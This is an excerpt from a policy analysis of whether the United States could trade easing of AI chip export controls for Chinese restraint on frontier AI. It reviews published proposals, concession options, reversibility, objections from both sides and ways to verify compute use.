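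Chinese officials could still believe that Washington wants to freeze China's position even if they choose not to say so. An official who believed this could support an incident channel because it would not help Washington do that, and he would see little point in repeating the accusation to negotiators who had refused to discuss chips. American officials have given him good grounds for the belief. In the interview about the military agreement, Bessent said American companies had to keep their technological lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

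Chinese officials probably both believe the freeze reading and use it tactically. They have reason to believe it about the chip controls, and they seem to decide how hard to press it based on what they might gain or lose. It is less clear whether they would read a serious American offer of restraint the same way, since they have not received one.

Trump has expressed a similar suspicion about China. After the Washington talks, he told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress in AI because the United States was far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Neither government's text records such a request, and days earlier he had said that China, too, wanted to leave AI as it was. He may have believed what he told reporters, but he also had an obvious political reason to present himself as refusing to slow down for Beijing.

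## Could easing the chip controls be a reciprocal step?

Neither government has publicly offered to trade chip access for AI restraint. Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 and H200 to China without asking for restraint in return, and in September 2026 the two sides arranged AI talks but left chips aside. The proposals for such a trade come from scholars and commentators, most of them writing for American readers.

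### What the proposals would trade

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes making access to advanced chips a benefit of membership in an international agreement. Members would regulate their frontier AI developers under common safety standards, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models from non-members. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, who would also assess one another. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

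Under O'Keefe's plan, countries must first show restraint to keep their access to chips. He wrote it for the United States and its democratic allies and left open whether China could join. He thought the agreement would be "seriously weakened" without China if China succeeded in building its own chip industry. But the threat of losing chips would restrain China most while it still needs imports, whereas O'Keefe's main reason for admitting China applies once it no longer needs them.

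*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import advanced chips only after an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. It also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs in a joint project. If the United States adopted both ideas, China could gain access to advanced chips by regulating its developers but still have no part in building the best models, and a Chinese official would have good reason to call that a freeze.

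Other writers propose easing the controls early to get talks going. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, calls for a US-China forum on artificial general intelligence and suggests that Washington loosen controls on inference hardware as a confidence-building measure. The essay doesn't specify what China would do in return or how anyone would check that buyers used the chips only for inference. Washington made much the same concession that summer when it allowed H20 sales again, though outside any AI talks.

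Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supported the chip controls in 2023, has described a more specific exchange. In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, he said he would not give up the controls unilaterally, but that removing or loosening them could be a "sweetener" for a deal against the spread of dangerous AI. Under that deal, both governments would review powerful models before release, and developers would stop publishing the models' parameters. Talks could start with the controls in place, and Washington would ease them only if that helped close the deal.

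Mallaby does not describe either country inspecting the other. The ban on open-weight releases would mostly not need inspections, because anyone can see when a developer has published a model. Lax safety reviews would be much harder to detect from outside.

China would give up a lot by banning open-weight models. They help Chinese developers win users abroad, and Cai Cuihong told Guancha.cn that China has a clear advantage in them. China's draft export controls of October 2026 exempt open-source technology. Beijing might therefore want much more than a few hundred thousand H200s in return for a ban. But one Chinese chief executive told Mallaby that he wasn't sure how much longer his company could keep its models open. If Beijing decided to restrict the most dangerous models for its own reasons, it could promise Washington that restriction in exchange for chips while giving up little.

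The two countries could also develop AI jointly. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that two nearly equal rivals should race less, because each has a serious chance of losing. They propose a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive, and with control and profits split equally. Transparency measures like those in New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, would reassure both governments that nobody was secretly running a better laboratory.

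Goldstein and Salib contrast their plan with chip restrictions but do not propose lifting them. A joint laboratory would still give Beijing more than a chip sale would, because Beijing would have equal control over a frontier model presumably trained on the best American hardware. They also concede that a country well ahead may have reason to race harder if each step brings a bigger reward than the last. An American official who looks at the compute lead rather than DeepSeek's results could accept their reasoning and still reject the laboratory.

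### Four possible concessions

Washington could ease the controls in several ways, which differ greatly in what they would give China and in how easily a later US administration could take it back.

| Concession | Value to Beijing | Cost to Washington | Can Washington reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise of no new controls | China keeps its present access to machines, servicing and chips | Gaps in the rules stay open | Yes, with a new rule or law |
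| Licensed chip sales to inspected data centres | More training capacity, but with foreign inspectors | A smaller compute lead | Only for future deliveries |
| Access through foreign cloud services | The newest chips, quickly | A smaller compute lead, though the chips stay abroad | Almost at once, except for models already trained |
| Relief on chipmaking equipment | More Chinese-made chips for years | Probably the largest and longest-lasting | Only partly, by stopping service and spare parts |

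A promise of no new controls would be a larger concession than it sounds. Beijing fought the MATCH Act and the November rule on rented chips harder than it pressed for the H200. A strict promise would also rule out most of the separate bills that Feith asked the Senate to pass to close gaps on direct chip sales, smuggling, remote access and chipmaking machines. The existing rules would become less effective over time, because Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just within the limits. And a president can make this promise only for his own administration, so Congress could still break it by passing the MATCH Act, which is attached to the annual defence bill.

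Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that the rules for licensed sales should protect America's lead in total compute instead of keeping China a chip generation behind. If the United States has nine units of compute to China's one, the ratio Parrack estimated, and decides that five to one would be safe, it could let China buy 0.8 units, which would almost double Chinese capacity.

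To set a limit on chip sales, Washington would need to know how much compute China already has, which it doesn't. The estimates that Feith cites imply that China has from 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, depending on how many chips smugglers have brought in. A limit based on the lower figure would allow far too many sales if the higher one were true. Inspections could narrow the range, but only if they covered smuggled chips, which their owners have good reason to hide.

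Cloud access is easier to control. In the spring 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby debated Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official. McGuire said that Chinese companies could at the time legally train models on American cloud services. He thought this loophole had become too large, but saw one advantage in it, which was that Washington can have a company's work shut off immediately if it all runs on American cloud services. Mallaby asked how anyone would do that if Chinese customers rented through front companies.

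A formal agreement could reduce that problem by requiring customers to identify themselves. Washington could also offer to suspend its November rule on rented chips, which is only weeks old. The Commerce Department could do this with a notice, much as both governments suspended their new measures in the rare-earths truce. That makes cloud access the easiest of the four concessions for Washington to offer, though also the one Beijing could rely on least.

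Chipmaking equipment is at the other extreme, since machines go on producing chips for years. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) calls the equipment a "decisive point of strategic leverage". For a Chinese government committed to self-reliance, easing the equipment controls would be worth more than any number of imported processors. But the US couldn't do this alone, since the Dutch and Japanese governments also restrict what their companies may sell.

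### Why delivered chips cannot be recalled

Washington can refuse or suspend an export licence before the chips leave. Once they are running in a Chinese data centre, it has no practical way to retrieve them, and ordinary chips keep working without its permission. In the podcast debate, McGuire said that stopping exports therefore takes a few years to have its full effect.

Suppose Washington allows exports of 50,000 chips a quarter for two years, then stops because China has broken the deal. Chinese companies keep the 400,000 chips already delivered, which lose importance only as newer ones appear. If the leading developers triple their computing power each year, the computing power of those chips relative to the leaders' falls to a third of its initial level after one year and a ninth after two.

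Washington could limit what either side would lose if the other cheated by licensing the chips in instalments, with one batch for each quarter in which China kept to an agreed limit on training. If China cheated and Washington found out within the quarter, China would gain only one batch of 50,000 chips. If Washington withheld a batch, China would have limited its training for three months without getting chips in return. O'Keefe warns of the same danger in sharing AI's benefits, since a country might defect and "still walk away with shared assets".

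But smaller batches protect both governments by shifting risk to the buyers. A company planning a cluster of 100,000 chips would have to start building with half of them and hope the two governments were still on good terms three months later. It might reasonably order from Huawei instead. Cloud access would avoid leaving buyers with half-built clusters, but a Chinese company that had already trained a model abroad and copied its parameters home could keep using the model after Washington closed the account.

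### The American case against easing

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, says Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He argues that as long as Beijing thinks it can catch up, it will refuse any meaningful limit or fail to keep one. In his view, loosening the controls would help China catch up and leave Washington hoping that Beijing acts in good faith. He instead wants a "maximum pressure" campaign that closes the loopholes and extends the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects that China would then have reason to accept limits, and would keep them for fear that Washington's better AI would detect cheating.

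His plan does offer Beijing modest limits on American AI in return, and he expects that a China that felt far behind and threatened would find them attractive. But he refuses to include chips in the trade.

McGuire's own history counts against part of this. He writes that American-Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantial before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, yet the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons throughout that period. Moscow refused Baruch's plan in 1946, when it had no bomb, and then built one. McGuire also reports that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. An invitation to negotiate from a country that had just doubled its lead would hardly reassure them. They might accept limits if they saw no other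 way to restrain the United States, but they might also spend more on catching up.

Critics of easing have a stronger argument when they say that Washington can give up this advantage only once. After Trump loosened the controls, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that "we are literally handing away our advantage", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. Sullivan and a co-author have written that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether superintelligence is close. If it is two years away, the chips China buys this year could matter enormously, but if progress levels off, Washington could sell the same chips at much less risk and might lose more from giving up the market.

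They also object on military grounds. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that H200 sales would "further enhance China's growing military". Chhabra points to military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting commercial technology to military use. Feith cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese army bought servers from Super Micro, an American company. A co-founder of Super Micro faces charges over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China.

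The Cairo Review replies that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. It adds that no government would let its military work run on a foreign cloud service. The point about cloud services is persuasive and counts in favour of cloud access. The point about civilian companies is weaker, because a civilian company can train a model that the military later adopts. Inspectors in a data centre could confirm that no military unit was using the chips, but they couldn't control who used the finished model.

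### Chinese doubts about a concession

A Chinese official would ask how long an American concession would last. Licences for the H20 and H200 had already come and gone, as Chinese commentators had expected. The specific fear that the next president would cancel a deal is easier to infer from American politics than to document in Chinese sources, but it is reasonable. The Trump administration stopped enforcing Biden's AI Diffusion Rule four months after its publication. Congress may also intervene. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills Feith supports, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and submit a certification to it before approving sensitive chip licences.

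Beijing also has to protect its own chipmakers' orders. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that sales meant to keep China dependent on American technology clash with Beijing's goal of self-reliance. FDD cited reports that Chinese authorities would exclude some of the approved American chips from domestic subsidy programmes, which would make those chips more expensive for buyers.

American opponents of easing say nearly the reverse. Feith told the Senate that reducing controls would "subsidize" China's drive for self-reliance, and Chhabra expects any trade of advanced technology for Chinese minerals to last only until China can make everything itself. Both sides may be right about different companies. Imported chips help Chinese AI developers but take sales from Chinese chipmakers, while imported chipmaking machines help the chipmakers. A government that cares most about self-reliance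 would therefore ask for the machines, which Washington is least willing to sell.

Chips are probably also becoming a weaker incentive. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the absence of chips from the May summit partly to Beijing's "reduced urgency" about getting relief from the controls. If that trend continues, Washington will have to offer newer chips each year to get the same restraint from Beijing.

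A concession on chips would not necessarily remove suspicion of American motives. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account connected to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that AI safety could become another way to contain China's technology, according to a syndicated column in Jewish World Review. Someone who believes that would look closely at whatever China had to do in return for the chips.

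### How anyone would check

If the US eased chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint on AI, it would need a way to tell whether China was holding back. Counting delivered chips wouldn't be enough, because the same cluster can serve customers one week and train a new model the next.

One approach is to build the check into the chips. Each chip could, for example, keep a tamper-resistant record of its work, and inspectors would add up the records to see whether a training run had exceeded the limit. O'Keefe describes early proposals to verify how chips have been used while keeping some information secret, and to prevent chips from working outside an approved setting. He adds that nobody yet knows how well such features would withstand a well-resourced adversary. A government that owns the chips and can take them apart is such an adversary.

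Congress is considering a simpler requirement in the Chip Security Act, which would make companies add technical measures to detect and prevent the diversion of chips to unauthorised buyers. This could help against smuggling, but knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing.

China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20. A chip that reports on its use to foreigners, or stops working without their approval, is close to what the regulator feared. Engineers might reduce the suspicion by letting both countries examine the design and by putting the same features into chips in American data centres. American companies would then have to accept that Chinese inspectors could learn something about their training runs.

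Checks inside American chips also cover less of China's computing power each year. TrendForce expected foreign suppliers to have about a fifth of China's AI server market in 2026. Even if their stronger chips provided half of the new computing power, a developer who wanted to break the limit could use the other half. Monitoring that half would require Beijing to put similar features into Huawei's chips and let Americans verify them.

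*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 blog post from Continuations, proposes that the US and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Governments would declare large sites, which satellites can recognise by their power supply and heat. Inspectors would account for the chips and could visit at short notice. A power limit would cover Huawei and Nvidia chips alike, but it would not reveal what the chips were being used for.

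The blog post does not offer to ease the chip controls, but its proposal would be fairer to China if Washington did. If American chips do twice as much computing per watt as Chinese ones, the United States would add twice as much compute as China under equal limits on power, and the chip controls would preserve that gap. If China could buy the same chips, equal limits would mean roughly equal additions. Easing the controls under such an agreement would make the limit itself more even, which a one-off sale of chips could not do.

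McGuire thinks any agreement constraining China's AI would currently be "impossible to verify". He probably overstates the difficulty of verifying a limit on very large data centres, but is probably about right for limits on what happens inside them. Goldstein and Salib believe governments need to watch only the very best models, since those require conspicuous industrial capacity. Their argument weakens as better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer chips.

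### What Chinese texts ask for

No prominent Chinese official document offers AI restraint in return for easing the chip controls. The Global AI Governance Initiative objects to coercive measures but doesn't promise anything if they end. The best evidence of such a condition remains the American accounts of the Geneva talks. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, has said that China would want export controls removed in return for cooperation, a broader term than restraint. A less well-known paper may spell out an exchange, and diplomats may have proposed one in private. In public, Beijing treats the controls as a wrong that Washington should correct, so it has little reason to offer anything in return for their removal.

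Cai doesn't make easing a condition either. The subjects she considers suitable for cooperation, where risks cross borders and no country can handle them alone, fall into four areas:

- In strategic security, the two countries could prevent AI from causing military miscalculation, above all by keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.
- In risk governance, they could agree on ways to test models and assess dangerous biological capabilities, report serious accidents, and refrain from using AI to attack hospitals, power grids and nuclear facilities. They could also develop compatible labels and watermarks for AI-generated content.
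- In public goods, they could work together on health, climate and disaster warnings.
- In global governance, they could help developing countries gain computing power and data skills and take part in making international rules.

MacCarthy and Schonander reach a similar position from the American side. They want the official dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Most of what Cai lists could fit into such a dialogue. A ban on attacking hospitals would need a firmer commitment, but neither country would have to train smaller models or slow its research to honor it, so Beijing would have no grounds to demand chips in return for lost progress.
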